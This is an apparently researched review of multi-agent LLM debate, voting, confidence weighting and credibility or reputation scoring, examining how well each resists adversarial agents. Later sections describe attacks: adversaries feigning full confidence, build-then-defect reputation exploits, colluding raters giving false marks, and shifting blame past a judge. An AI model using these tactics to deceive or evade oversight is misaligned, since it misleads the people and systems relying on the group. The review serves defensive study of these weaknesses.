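Agents seem to gain little accuracy from debating before they vote. *Debate or Vote* compares voting on the first answers with debating first, using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5 7B, a vote on the first answers was right 76.9% of the time, while the best of nine debate formats reached 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The largest loss was in arithmetic, where three rounds of open debate lowered Qwen's accuracy from 99% to 67%. With a larger Qwen model, tested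 on two benchmarks, the two procedures gave almost the same results.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that debate improved accuracy slightly. Groups of three identical agents debated questions on knowledge, values and safety, while agents in control groups reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. After three rounds of debate, accuracy was higher than in the first vote by 1.2 points with Qwen3.5 9B, 1.2 points with Gemma 4 E4B and a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points with Llama 3.1 8B. However, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often than in the control groups, by 3.1, 3.6 and 7.4 points respectively.

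The agents' errors also became more alike. Batra and colleagues followed some groups for twelve rounds and looked at questions on which the agents had initially disagreed. By the end, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had reconsidered alone. When three-round debates turned a two-to-one split into unanimity, the agents settled on the majority's original answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

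A single round of sharing verdicts and reasons can remove nearly all visible disagreement. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), Shu asked seven models from seven companies whether computer programs were correct, then showed each model the others' verdicts with excerpts from their reasons. On the 291 programs for which all seven gave a readable verdict in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three, while accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Unanimous wrong verdicts rose from 8 to 22. The 309 excluded programs had drawn more disagreement at the start, so these figures describe the easier cases.

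Before the debate, 16 of the panel's 24 errors had at least one dissenting vote, which could have prompted a closer look. After three rounds, all 22 remaining errors were unanimous. One model that had spotted a bug gave way, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

Little of this convergence required good arguments. In a comparison on 280 programs, asking the models to reconsider without showing them other verdicts produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. Showing them the real verdicts without reasons produced 91.5%. When Shu showed the models random verdicts with stock justifications, about nine in ten of the changes they made were towards the random majority. A group that wants to preserve disagreement should therefore record its first answers before asking any member to reconsider.

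Batra and colleagues found a larger role for arguments. In their tests with Qwen, a peer's reasoning without its final answer shifted an agent's preference about twice as much as the answer alone. Shu counted unanimous panels, while Batra and colleagues measured how much messages shifted individual agents' preferences. Their results are compatible if agents follow a visible majority where there is one and otherwise respond to arguments. If so, a lone adversary in a large group would have to rely on argument, and conformity would work against it as long as most honest agents started out right. On questions that already divide the honest agents, it could persuade one or two of them, and the others could then conform.

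### When debate corrects errors

Debate can help because agents sometimes correct one another. In *Debate or Vote*, the first vote by Qwen2.5 7B was right on 79.4% of professional medicine questions, and some forms of debate reached 81.6%. When the agents took on different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the first vote scored 82.4% and the best debate 84.2%. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* reports that effective teams overturned a wrong consensus, and that valid reasoning was the best predictor of improvement. In Shu's panel, the debate corrected two majority verdicts and made no correct verdict wrong.

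An experiment in *Debate or Vote* suggests that debate could do much better. It froze each agent's answer once that answer was correct, so debate could add correct answers but not remove them. After five rounds of open debate, Qwen's average accuracy rose to 82.9%, six points above the first vote. Freezing answers this way requires knowing which are correct, so the result is an upper limit and the method can't be used in practice. Two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the correct one. In one, agents kept their answer if it matched the majority, and in the other they switched to the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised the average accuracy of ordinary debate to about 76% in the best formats, still slightly below the first vote.

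These gains come from groups in which every agent was trying to be right. Debate added 1.2 points in such groups for two of the models tested by Batra and colleagues, but it subtracted an average of 13.4 points for Qwen 1.5 in the 2024 experiments, where one agent was a persuasive adversary. If both figures applied to the same system, debate would do more harm than good once more than about one group in twelve contained an adversary. This threshold is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different models and tasks.

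Training agents to resist all persuasion would not be a good solution either, because agents that never change their answers cannot learn from a peer that is right. Agents need to respond more to correct arguments than to incorrect ones, and on hard questions that requires much of the skill needed to find the answer.

### Why a weight at the final vote comes too late

Suppose a reputation scheme has identified the adversary among the five agents and cut its voting weight to zero. If the adversary has already persuaded two of the four honest agents, the vote is tied two to two. If it has persuaded three, the group still returns the wrong answer, by three votes to one.

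Unanimity limits the scheme even more, because no weights can recover an answer that every agent has abandoned. In Shu's panel, weights could in principle have changed the verdict on 60.5% of the programs before the debate, but on at most 4.8% after one round. Shu also tested replacing one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. This corrected the group's decision in 8 of 2,037 substitutions before the debate and never changed a decision afterward, since a more trustworthy voter can help only while the others still disagree.

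Persuasion also distorts the record used to calculate the scores. If a scheme scores the agents' final answers against the truth, an honest agent persuaded of a wrong answer loses as much reputation as the adversary that misled it. Scoring the first answers would protect the honest agent, but it would miss an adversary that first gives the correct answer and later argues for a wrong one. A scheme would have to record each agent's first and final answers, and who persuaded whom.

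The agents' own explanations are an uncertain guide to why they change their minds. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among agents that changed their minds during the debate, this forced answer already matched their new answer in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 35% in the control groups. Many of the reasons these agents wrote down therefore came after the decision they were supposed to explain.

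Showing reputation scores during the debate creates a further danger, because an agent that has built up a good score would gain persuasive power as well as voting weight. Batra and colleagues described a peer as having either a strong or a poor record on similar questions. The strong record raised the odds that an agent would prefer the peer's answer to its own by a factor of 1.7 with Qwen, 2.4 with Llama and 6.7 with Gemma. Calling the peer a professor instead of a member of the public had a smaller effect in all three models.

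The score can still help if it is used earlier, for example to decide whose messages the agents read. If the group votes before it debates, the weights apply to answers that no adversary has influenced, so a vote weighted by credibility learned from past results can be compared fairly with a plain majority vote.

### Can an adversary feign confidence?

Confidence-weighted voting weights each agent's vote by its stated confidence. It needs no history, so it works from the first task. ReConcile, a system described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), corrects for differences in how models use the confidence scale and shows the reasoning of confident agents to those that disagree.

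Even honest agents report confidence badly. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that raw confidence scores often failed to show which of two disagreeing agents knew the answer. In debates between GPT-4o mini and the small model Phi on general-knowledge questions, adjusting the scores to match the agents' actual accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 80.1% to 83.5%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains agents both to report their confidence accurately and to consider other agents' confidence. That should help an honest group, but agents that have learned to rely on stated confidence may also be easier to mislead with a false report of it.

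How much a false statement can achieve depends on the voting rule. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, use a procedure with two steps:

1. Each agent adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than itself.
2. The group returns the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie.

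If six honest agents each give the correct answer with a confidence of 0.95 and an adversary gives a wrong one with 1.0, the adversary wins at either step because its answer has the higher average confidence. If the group instead summed the confidences, as ReConcile does after its correction, the honest agents would win by 5.7 to 1.0, because the adversary would have only the weight of one very confident agent.

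Zheng and colleagues tested their procedure on groups of seven agents, six of them faulty, with ten questions per task chosen so that strong models did well and weak ones badly. When every agent could read every other, self-reported confidence raised the agents' average accuracy from 70% to 90% on school mathematics, but only from 26% to 30% on judging whether requests were safe. They also estimated confidence from the models' internal activations, using a classifier trained on correct and incorrect answers. This raised accuracy to 100% on both tasks, although only one agent in seven had been right at first. An adversary cannot raise this estimate just by claiming more confidence, but whoever runs the group needs access to every model's internal activations.

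Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the self-reported version with four strong and two weak honest agents and one adversary that always reported a confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. The strong agents, which ran on GPT-5, fell from 85% to 17%. Every agent had instructions to adopt the more confident answer, so the adversary did not need to out-argue them. On 100 mathematics problems, with older and weaker models, the average fell from 52.7% to 42.3%.

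In their alternative, each agent ignores stated confidence and scores its own answer and those of its neighbours. It then discards a fixed number of the worst answers that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. With the same adversary, average accuracy stayed at 69.5% on the commonsense questions and rose slightly, from 53.7% to 54.1%, on the mathematics problems. Scoring adds a model call for every agent in every round.

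This prevents false confidence reports but not persuasion, because the scores still depend on how convincing the receiving agents find an answer. Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent, but not that the kept answers are correct. A wrong answer with a convincing argument can score highly, stay in the discussion and influence the next round.

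## Credibility scores learned from the team's results

Instead of marking each agent's final answer, which penalizes misled agents too, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, reward or penalize the whole group for its answer, then divide the result among the agents according to their influence. They call the resulting reputation score a credibility score. Each question goes through five steps:

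1. The agents answer, exchange messages and may revise their answers.
2. An aggregator combines the answers into one, giving more weight to agents with higher credibility scores.
3. A judge compares the group's answer with a reference answer, if there is one, and gives the group a reward r between −1 and 1.
4. Each agent receives a contribution score, which is its share of the influence on the group's answer. The shares add up to 1.
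5. Each agent's credibility score rises or falls according to its contribution and the reward.

An agent that talks the others into a wrong answer loses credibility because it contributed heavily to the failure. The agents never see their contribution scores, which makes the scores harder to manipulate.

Step 4 is the difficult one. It requires working out who earned a shared reward, which is known as the credit assignment problem and also arises when developers train groups of agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a shared reward can encourage free-riding.

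### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

One solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed in the early 1950s for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine that the agents join the group one at a time, and credit each with the change in reward that its arrival causes. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining. As a formula,

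φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · ( R(S ∪ {i}) − R(S) )

where N is the number of agents, the sum runs over every set S of agents that leaves out agent i, and R(S) is the reward for the answer that S would give on its own.

Suppose agents A and B are right, C is wrong, and the group takes a majority vote. The group earns 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 if it ties or has no members. The table shows the credit each agent gets in each order.

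| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5/6 | 5/6 | −2/3 |

The three values add up to 1, the group's reward. *SAVOIR* (2026), which uses Shapley values to credit individual utterances in a conversation, lists this among four properties that make the method fair. The other three are that agents with identical effects get equal values, that an agent with no effect gets zero, and that values from separate tasks can be added together.

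Leave-one-out, which needs less computation, removes one agent at a time and measures how much the reward drops. In the example, C scores zero because A and B win with or without it. If all three agents were right, each would score zero, since the other two would still give the right answer, whereas each agent's Shapley value would be 1/3. *Compositional RL* (2026) compared the two methods on groups of four models, using four datasets and four ways of collaborating, including debate. The correlation was 0.66 between the methods' scores, but only 0.42 between their rankings of the models.

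When the group fails, multiplying the Shapley values by the reward, as step 5 does, reverses their signs. If B is wrong as well, the group's reward is −1, and the values are 2/3 for A and −5/6 each for B and C. A helped and the other two did harm, but multiplying by −1 would lower A's credibility and raise theirs. The conference version of the paper fixes this by adding the requirement that contributions sum to 1. Dividing each value by the total, −1, gives −2/3 for A and 5/6 each for B and C, and multiplying by the reward then restores the correct signs.

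The exact calculation needs a reward for every possible subgroup, so the work grows quickly with team size. A team of three agents has 7 subgroups, a team of five has 31 and a team of ten has 1,023. If the agents talk, each subgroup also has to hold its own debate, because its members would have read different messages without the rest of the team. This is feasible for small groups, since *Compositional RL* obtained exact values for debates among four models. Ebrahimi and colleagues, however, consider it infeasible in practice and use Shapley values only when agents do not communicate and a formula combines their answers.

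### Asking a judge who contributed

When agents do communicate, Ebrahimi and colleagues give a judge the final answer, each agent's own answer and the log of their messages. The judge gives each agent a number between 0 and 1, and can take into account who changed an answer after reading whose message. Unlike a Shapley value, this number cannot be negative, so if a group succeeds despite an agent's efforts to mislead it, the lowest number the judge can give that agent is zero.

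Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that the judge's numbers resemble Shapley values, citing as evidence that credibility scores develop in similar ways under both methods. But they used the judge for agents that communicated and Shapley values for agents that did not, so they never compared the two on the same debate.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compared a language model's estimates of agents' contributions with exact Shapley values. Three agents worked separately on parts of 50 medical questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated how much each had contributed to the combined answer. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.479 with those from the Shapley values, on a scale where 1 means that every pair of agents is in the right order and 0 means that half are. Ignoring ties, this means that about three pairs in four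 were in the right order. Leave-one-out did slightly better, at 0.575.

A more structured method reached 0.814 at the same cost as the judge. A language model traces each scored point in the final answer back to the statements that support it, and a formula divides the credit among the agents that made those statements. Debates are probably harder to analyse than these medical answers, because the agents here did not influence one another.

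Another option is to rerun part of the debate. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace one message, let the remaining agents continue from that point, and measure how the reward changes. This works if the log contains everything the later agents read. In a chain of two agents, they ranked alternative messages by rerunning the rest of the task four times for each message. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.69 with one based on 16 reruns, close to the 0.73 between two 16-rerun rankings. A model trained to predict the value of a message reached only 0.29.

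Chen and colleagues designed their method to train agents, and it would have to change before it could produce reputation scores. It credits each message by comparing it with others the same agent might have written. If all of an adversary's possible messages are equally misleading, the agent's average credit is zero however much harm it does. A reputation scheme would instead have to compare each message with an honest agent's, or with no message at all.

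### The printed update rule and the reported scores

Write Cᵢ for agent i's credibility score and cᵢ for its contribution. The rule in the paper is

new Cᵢ = old Cᵢ · (1 + η · cᵢ · r)

where η is a learning rate that controls how fast scores change. Ebrahimi and colleagues give its value as 0.1 in their conference slides. Scores start at a default such as 0.5 in the paper, and at 1/N in the slides.

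The paper's examples do not follow this rule. In one, the correct answer is D, the group answers C, and the reward is −1. Under the printed rule, every agent with a positive contribution should lose credibility, but the reported scores do not change this way.

| Agent | Contribution | Score before | Printed rule | Reported score after | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.4593 | 0.4524 | 0.4617 | 0.4616 |
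| 2 | 0.20 | 0.4143 | 0.4060 | 0.4143 | 0.4143 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.4224 | 0.4140 | 0.4225 | 0.4224 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.4711 | 0.4593 | 0.4688 | 0.4687 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.4655 | 0.4562 | 0.4656 | 0.4655 |

The last column subtracts the average contribution before multiplying:

new Cᵢ = old Cᵢ · (1 + η · (cᵢ − 1/N) · r)

With five agents, the average contribution is 0.2. After a failure, an agent that contributed less than this gains credibility, and one that contributed more loses it. In the paper's second example, the reward is again −1. Two agents with a contribution of 0 gained about 2%, two with 0.4 lost about 2%, and one with 0.2 stayed the same. The adjusted rule matches all ten reported scores across both examples to within 0.0002, so the experiments probably used it or something very close. However, the preprint of May 2025, the conference version of December 2025 and the slides all print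 the unadjusted rule.

The difference has little effect on the agents' relative weights, but it does change the overall level of the scores. In the table, agent 1 improves on agent 4 by about 1% under either rule. However, five agents that start at 0.5 and always share the credit equally would pass the stated maximum of 1 after 36 correct answers under the printed rule, while under the adjusted rule they would stay at 0.5.

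Neither rule depends on whether an agent's own answer was right. In the second example, the correct answer was B and the group answered C. The two agents that gained credibility had both finished on A, which was also wrong. A fifth agent answered C throughout, yet the judge rated its contribution as average and it kept the highest score in the group. Three of the five agents were adversarial but only two lost credibility, so at least one adversary was not penalized.

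Scores also change slowly. If the judge blames three adversaries equally for every failure and never blames the two honest agents, each failure raises an honest agent's score by 2% and lowers an adversary's by 1.3%. The honest agents can outvote the adversaries only once their scores are more than 1.5 times as high, which takes 13 failures if all five agents start with equal scores.

### From scores to an answer

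Ebrahimi and colleagues describe two ways to use the scores. The first, for agents that do not communicate, starts by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It averages the embeddings, weighting each by its agent's credibility score:

x⁺ = (1/N) · Σᵢ Cᵢ · v(oᵢ)

where v(oᵢ) is the embedding of agent i's answer. The group returns the answer whose embedding points in the direction closest to that of this average, called the weighted centroid. The method can compare long answers that no two agents word in the same way, which a vote cannot do. It may be less suitable for mathematics, since a solution with one wrong number can read almost exactly like the correct one.

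The other way is to use a coordinator, a language model that reads every agent's answer and score, then writes the final answer. In the experiments, the coordinator was the same small model as the agents. No formula sets how much weight it gives a score of 0.47 compared with 0.41, so the agents have no fixed voting weights.

The scores themselves would often be too close together to decide a vote. In the second example, the two highest scores add up to 0.998 and the other three to 1.221, so the three lower-scoring agents would still outvote the top two if they agreed. A group also cannot turn a credibility score into a log-odds weight, because the score, unlike a beta score, does not estimate how often an agent is right.

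### A test with three adversaries among five agents

In the main experiments, two honest agents worked with three adversarial ones. The adversaries had instructions to give plausible wrong answers without revealing their role. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o mini was the judge.

The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (harder mathematics), MMLU-MS (multiple-choice questions on high-school mathematics and statistics) and ResearchQA (open-ended questions that people had typed into search engines). The ResearchQA questions have no single correct answer, so the results on them depend on the judge's opinion.

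Ebrahimi and colleagues tried three communication patterns. In the first, the agents worked alone and the weighted centroid determined the answer. In the second, they exchanged messages over six links, drawn at random for each question from the ten possible pairs, with repeats allowed. In the third, they formed a chain in order of credibility, and each exchanged messages only with its neighbours. The table shows accuracy with the credibility coordinator for the last two patterns. Brackets show the gain in percentage points over "naive coordination", in which the same coordinator does not see the scores.

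| Agents and pattern | GSM8K | MMLU-MS | MATH | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random links | 47.5 (+8) | 35.5 (+15) | 40.0 (+7) | 52.0 (+51) |
| Llama, chain | 43.0 (+20) | 44.0 (+16) | 32.0 (+15) | 84.0 (+20) |
| Mistral, random links | 12.0 (+6) | 21.0 (+9) | 11.5 (+5.5) | 86.0 (+14) |
| Mistral, chain | 13.0 (+11) | 32.0 (+6) | 8.0 (+6) | 77.0 (−7) |
| Qwen, random links | 75.5 (+10.5) | 43.0 (+25.5) | 65.0 (no gain given) | 59.0 (+17) |
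| Qwen, chain | 60.0 (+10) | 52.0 (+10) | 59.8 (+9) | 90.0 (+5) |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 comparisons, so a coordinator surrounded by adversaries benefits from knowing the agents' records. The largest gain reflects a low baseline as much as the scores, because without them the Llama coordinator reached only 1% on ResearchQA.

The chain uses reputation before the final decision by limiting which agents hear from one another. It beat random links with all three models on the multiple-choice questions, but did worse on GSM8K with Llama and Qwen.

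When the agents worked alone, the scores helped much less. With Llama, the centroid was more accurate with credibility weights than with equal weights, by 3.6 points on GSM8K, 5.75 on MATH and 2 on MMLU-MS. These gains best isolate the effect of the weights, because a fixed formula applied them and nothing else changed.

The agents that worked alone also did surprisingly well on GSM8K. The equal-weight centroid of their answers was right 54.0% of the time, whereas Llama agents that communicated reached at most 47.5%, even with credibility scores. The two figures come from different aggregators, but they fit the earlier evidence for voting before the debate.

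### Credibility against a majority vote

Naive coordination is a weak baseline because it relies on a small model that has just read the adversaries' arguments. Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared the credibility coordinator with a majority vote on two of the benchmarks, using the same agents and links. Over 100 multiple-choice questions, the credibility coordinator was the most accurate with all three models, and the majority vote came second. On GSM8K, the majority vote came first and the credibility coordinator second.

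Ebrahimi and colleagues found that adversaries sometimes abandoned their wrong answers and finished on the correct one, perhaps to hide their role or because an honest agent had persuaded them. This may explain why a majority vote does well even when most of the voters are adversarial. They suggest that credibility scores did worse on GSM8K because contributions are harder to judge when the reasoning has many steps. The judge's mistakes then distort the scores, which a majority vote doesn't use, and the coordinator sometimes favours an adversary.

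The form of the answers probably matters too. Suppose both honest agents are right, and each of the three adversaries independently picks one of three wrong options. The adversaries all choose different options 22% of the time, and the correct answer then wins by two votes to one. They split two to one 67% of the time, which produces a tie, and all agree 11% of the time, which makes the wrong answer win. If coin tosses settle the ties, the majority vote is right 56% of the time. The answers in GSM8K are numbers, so independent errors would rarely match, and two correct votes would nearly always win. Colluding adversaries could remove this advantage by agreeing on one wrong number, but the experiments did not test collusion.

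The comparison favours the credibility coordinator in two ways. The judge used a reference answer to set the reward after every question, so the scores drew on information that a majority vote does not use. The coordinator also read the agents' answers, including any reasoning, while a majority vote only counts them. A fairer test would include a vote weighted by each agent's own record of right and wrong answers, such as the beta score. Such a vote would use the same reference answers without estimating each agent's contribution. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not include one, so their results cannot show whether dividing the credit works better than marking each agent's answers right or wrong.

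They also varied the number of adversaries among the five agents from one to four, using the multiple-choice questions. The credibility coordinator stayed within two points of 31%, while the other methods fluctuated and never exceeded 24%. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions. The other methods did no better than that even when four of the five agents were honest, which suggests that the agents could not answer the questions reliably. The experiment therefore shows that the scores helped weak agents, but not how much protection they would give a capable group, although Ebrahimi and colleagues take it as evidence that the system is robust.

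The credibility coordinator again did best in a test with one honest agent and four adversaries in a chain. However, only its chain was ordered by credibility, so part of its advantage may come from the agents' positions.

More communication made the other methods less accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, the credibility coordinator scored about ten points higher than they did and was less sensitive to the number of links. Its accuracy levelled off at six links and fell beyond seven. More links also make the log longer, so the system may have to compress it before the judge can read it, which can remove evidence of who persuaded whom.

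### Everything depends on the judge

The judge rates the group's answer and divides the credit among the agents, and a mistake in either task can reward the wrong agents. If it accepts a wrong answer, the agents that contributed most to it gain credibility. If it correctly rejects an answer but blames the wrong agent, an honest agent loses credibility and the adversary keeps its own.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a weaker judge by replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B. The Qwen agents' accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54% from 75.5%, which leaves 21.5% if the figure means percentage points or about 35% if it means a proportion. The agents' scores swung up and down instead of separating honest agents from adversaries. The weaker judge also sometimes failed to follow the format, returning two numbers for a group of five agents.

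On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, GPT-4o mini often accepted programs that did not work, even though it received a reference solution and the test functions for each task. On a sample of 50 tasks, one Llama agent solved 16 before the agents communicated. Afterwards, the credibility coordinator solved 8 in the chain and 6 with random links. A single agent solved 8 with either pattern, so the scores brought no benefit. Running the available tests would have given better feedback, because it would have shown which programs worked without relying on a language model's opinion.

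A stronger judge would reduce these errors, but it might also make the group unnecessary. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that giving the task directly to the stronger model could work better, and they raise the same objection to an earlier system that ends with a powerful summarizing model. They do not report how well GPT-4o mini answers the questions alone. Cost is also a problem because every round requires two calls to the judge, and the researchers could not afford many experiments with a larger judge.

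The objection is weaker where an answer is easier to check than to produce. A group could also learn its scores on practice questions with known answers, then work without a judge. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that a group can switch to any communication pattern once it has learned the scores. But fixed scores would not reflect any later change in an agent's behaviour.

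Newer models still have trouble assigning blame. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked three models to find the one error inserted into each of 311 runs of an agent playing a text-based game. Each run had 30 steps. GPT-4.1 found the right step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

In a second test, closer to what a reputation judge has to do, GPT-4.1 read conversations among several agents and had to name all those at fault. It named exactly the right agents 20.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for a rule that blamed everyone. On a measure that gives partial credit, the two were almost equal, at 50.0% and 49.2%. That measure would be misleading for a credibility system, because if the judge blames everyone equally, the adjusted update rule leaves every score unchanged.

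A judge trained for the task can seem more reliable than it is. Xu and Gao trained two small models on examples from the text-based game, and both found at least 99.7% of the errors. But the inserted errors had left an accidental clue, because the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9. An adversary that found such a clue could use it to shift the blame to another agent.

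### Ways to game the score

An adversary can try to mislead the others and then return to the correct answer before the debate ends. A scheme that scores only final answers would miss this, but a judge that reads the whole log might notice it. In the first of the two examples, the agent that lost the most credibility had argued for C, the group's eventual wrong answer, before finishing on D, the correct one. The paper does not identify the adversaries in that example, so it is unclear whether the judge caught an adversary or penalized an honest agent for correcting itself.

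Under the adjusted rule, an adversary can also gain credibility easily by staying in the background while the group fails. If the judge considers an agent uninvolved, the agent's score rises 2% with each failure, whether or not its own answer was right, and doubles after about 35 failures. Colluding adversaries could have some members cause the failures and take the blame while another stays quiet and builds up its score.

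The more serious threat is a build-then-defect attack. Suppose that the adjusted rule also applies to successes, and that five agents start at 0.2 and answer 80 questions correctly. If the judge gives one agent 0.4 of the credit each time and the others 0.15 each, the favoured agent's score rises to 0.975, while the other four fall to a combined 0.536. In a weighted vote, the favoured agent could then outvote the other four on the next six questions, even if the judge blamed it entirely for every failure. If the judge split the blame equally, the scores would not change and the attack could continue indefinitely.

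A coordinator that reads the arguments might resist an attacker better than a weighted vote would. But it might also trust the attacker because of its high score, as the models Batra and colleagues tested did when they were told that a peer had a strong record.

None of the experiments measured what happens when an adversary exploits a good reputation, because the adversaries attacked from the first question and never earned one. Ebrahimi and colleagues also note that their adversaries, which were ordinary models following instructions, became easier to influence over several rounds, and that models trained to deceive might evade the scores. Zhang and colleagues later tested agents that earn a reputation before they attack, but did not include this credibility system in their comparison.

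## Agents that rate one another

A group that has neither the true answers nor a trustworthy judge can have its members rate one another. This takes little extra work, because agents in a debate already read each other's work, but members can distort the scores by giving false ratings.

### Marks from teammates

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, use peer ratings to decide which agents should work on the next task. DRF stands for dynamic reputation filtering, and it works as follows:

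1. A coordinating agent picks a team.
2. Each member proposes a solution and sends it to the others.
3. In the next round, each member marks the solutions it received. No agent marks its own.
4. After several rounds, DRF combines the marks for each agent into a task score.
5. The agent's reputation rises if the task score reaches a pass mark, and falls if it does not.

Step 4 gives more weight to raters with better reputations. If qⱼᵢ is the mark that agent j gives agent i, and rⱼ is agent j's reputation, agent i's task score is

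qᵢ = Σⱼ φⱼ · qⱼᵢ, where φⱼ = e^rⱼ / Σₖ e^rₖ

Reputations lie between 0 and 1, so the most trusted rater counts at most e (about 2.7) times as much as the least trusted one.

Lou and colleagues describe reputation as a measure of both honesty and capability, but DRF combines the two in a single score. An honest agent that programs badly can end up with the same score as a skilled one that sabotages its programs. The score also depends only on an agent's solutions, and nobody checks the ratings it gives other agents. An agent that solves tasks well can therefore rate its rivals unfairly low without losing reputation, and its ratings gain weight as its reputation grows.

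With the default settings, step 5 adds 0.1 · q · (1 − r) to the reputation after a pass and subtracts 0.1 · q · r after a failure. Suppose task scores run from 0 to 1, the passing score is 0.6, and an agent's reputation starts at 0.5. A score of 0.9 raises its reputation to 0.545. A score of 0.5 lowers it to 0.475, but a much worse score of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.495. But Lou and colleagues write that lower scores cause larger drops. Replacing q with 1 − q in the penalty would achieve this, and the score of 0.1 would then lower the reputation to 0.455.

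To pick a team, DRF uses an upper confidence bound, a standard method for choosing between options of uncertain quality. It adds a bonus to each agent's reputation that shrinks as the agent gets more work:

reputation + √(2 · ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the group has chosen this agent and N is the total for all agents. Here is how three agents would compare after 30 choices, leaving aside their prices.

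| Agent | Reputation | Times chosen | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 20 | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| B | 0.6 | 8 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 1.84 | 2.34 |

C comes first because the group knows least about it. If the group picks one agent at a time and C fails every task with a score of 0.5, C still gets four tasks in a row before B overtakes it. (The full formula also adds an agent's price, which would favour expensive agents. DRF chose cheaper agents than its rivals did in the tests, so the program probably reverses the price.)

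Giving work to doubtful agents wastes some tasks, but it also produces ratings that help expose liars. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) simulated a rating service whose users chose partners in three ways. They measured detection of liars with the F1 score, which is 1 when a system catches every liar and accuses nobody else. Random choice scored 1.00, and choice in proportion to reputation scored 0.94. When users refused to work with any agent whose reputation was below a fixed threshold, the F1 score fell to 0.07, because suspects no longer received the ratings that would have exposed them.

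In DRF, agents whose reputation reaches 0.9 join the team without competing for a place. Lou and colleagues also exempt them from further reputation checks, although the published algorithm still updates their reputations. An agent that starts with a reputation of 0.5 and scores 0.9 on every task reaches the threshold after 18 tasks. If it then scored 0.1 on every task, its reputation would fall back to 0.5 after about 60 tasks under the printed penalty, or after 7 under the intended one.

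In the tests, every agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, with instructions to work at low, medium or high ability. About 30% of the agents were told to work at low ability and about 30% at high ability. DRF solved 84.3% of the programming tasks in HumanEval with six agents to choose from, and 92.9% with 18. This was about four points better than DyLAN, an earlier system in which agents also rate one another. On logic puzzles, DRF beat DyLAN by 1.5 to 4.3 points.

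These results show that peer ratings can find weak agents, but they provide little evidence about dishonest ones, because Lou and colleagues treated malice as a form of low ability. Their "malicious" agents gave random or wrong solutions but, like all the other agents, were instructed to mark strictly. No agent lied in its ratings, colluded, or tried to persuade the others of a wrong answer. Lou and colleagues also did not compare DRF with a plain majority vote among the same agents.

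### How two colluders can reverse the ranking

Suppose four agents, A, B, X and Y, each rate the other three. A and B are honest and do good work, which deserves a mark of 0.9. X and Y do poor work, which deserves 0.5, and have agreed to give each other 1 and everybody else 0.

| Agent | Marks received | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 from B, 0 from X, 0 from Y | 0.30 |
| B | 0.9 from A, 0 from X, 0 from Y | 0.30 |
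| X | 0.5 from A, 0.5 from B, 1 from Y | 0.67 |
| Y | 0.5 from A, 0.5 from B, 1 from X | 0.67 |

The colluders make up half of the group but end up with more than twice the score of the honest agents. Since agents do not rate themselves, each honest agent gets two of its three marks from colluders. With the same marks, it would take five honest agents for the two colluders to score lower than the honest agents.

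Harsher marks from honest agents would help. If A and B gave good work 1 and bad work 0, three honest agents would outrank the two colluders. Chard and colleagues found something similar with scripted raters that marked this way. Agents that gave everybody else 0 did little harm while they were a minority, but once they approached half of the raters, the system wrongly condemned nearly all the honest agents.

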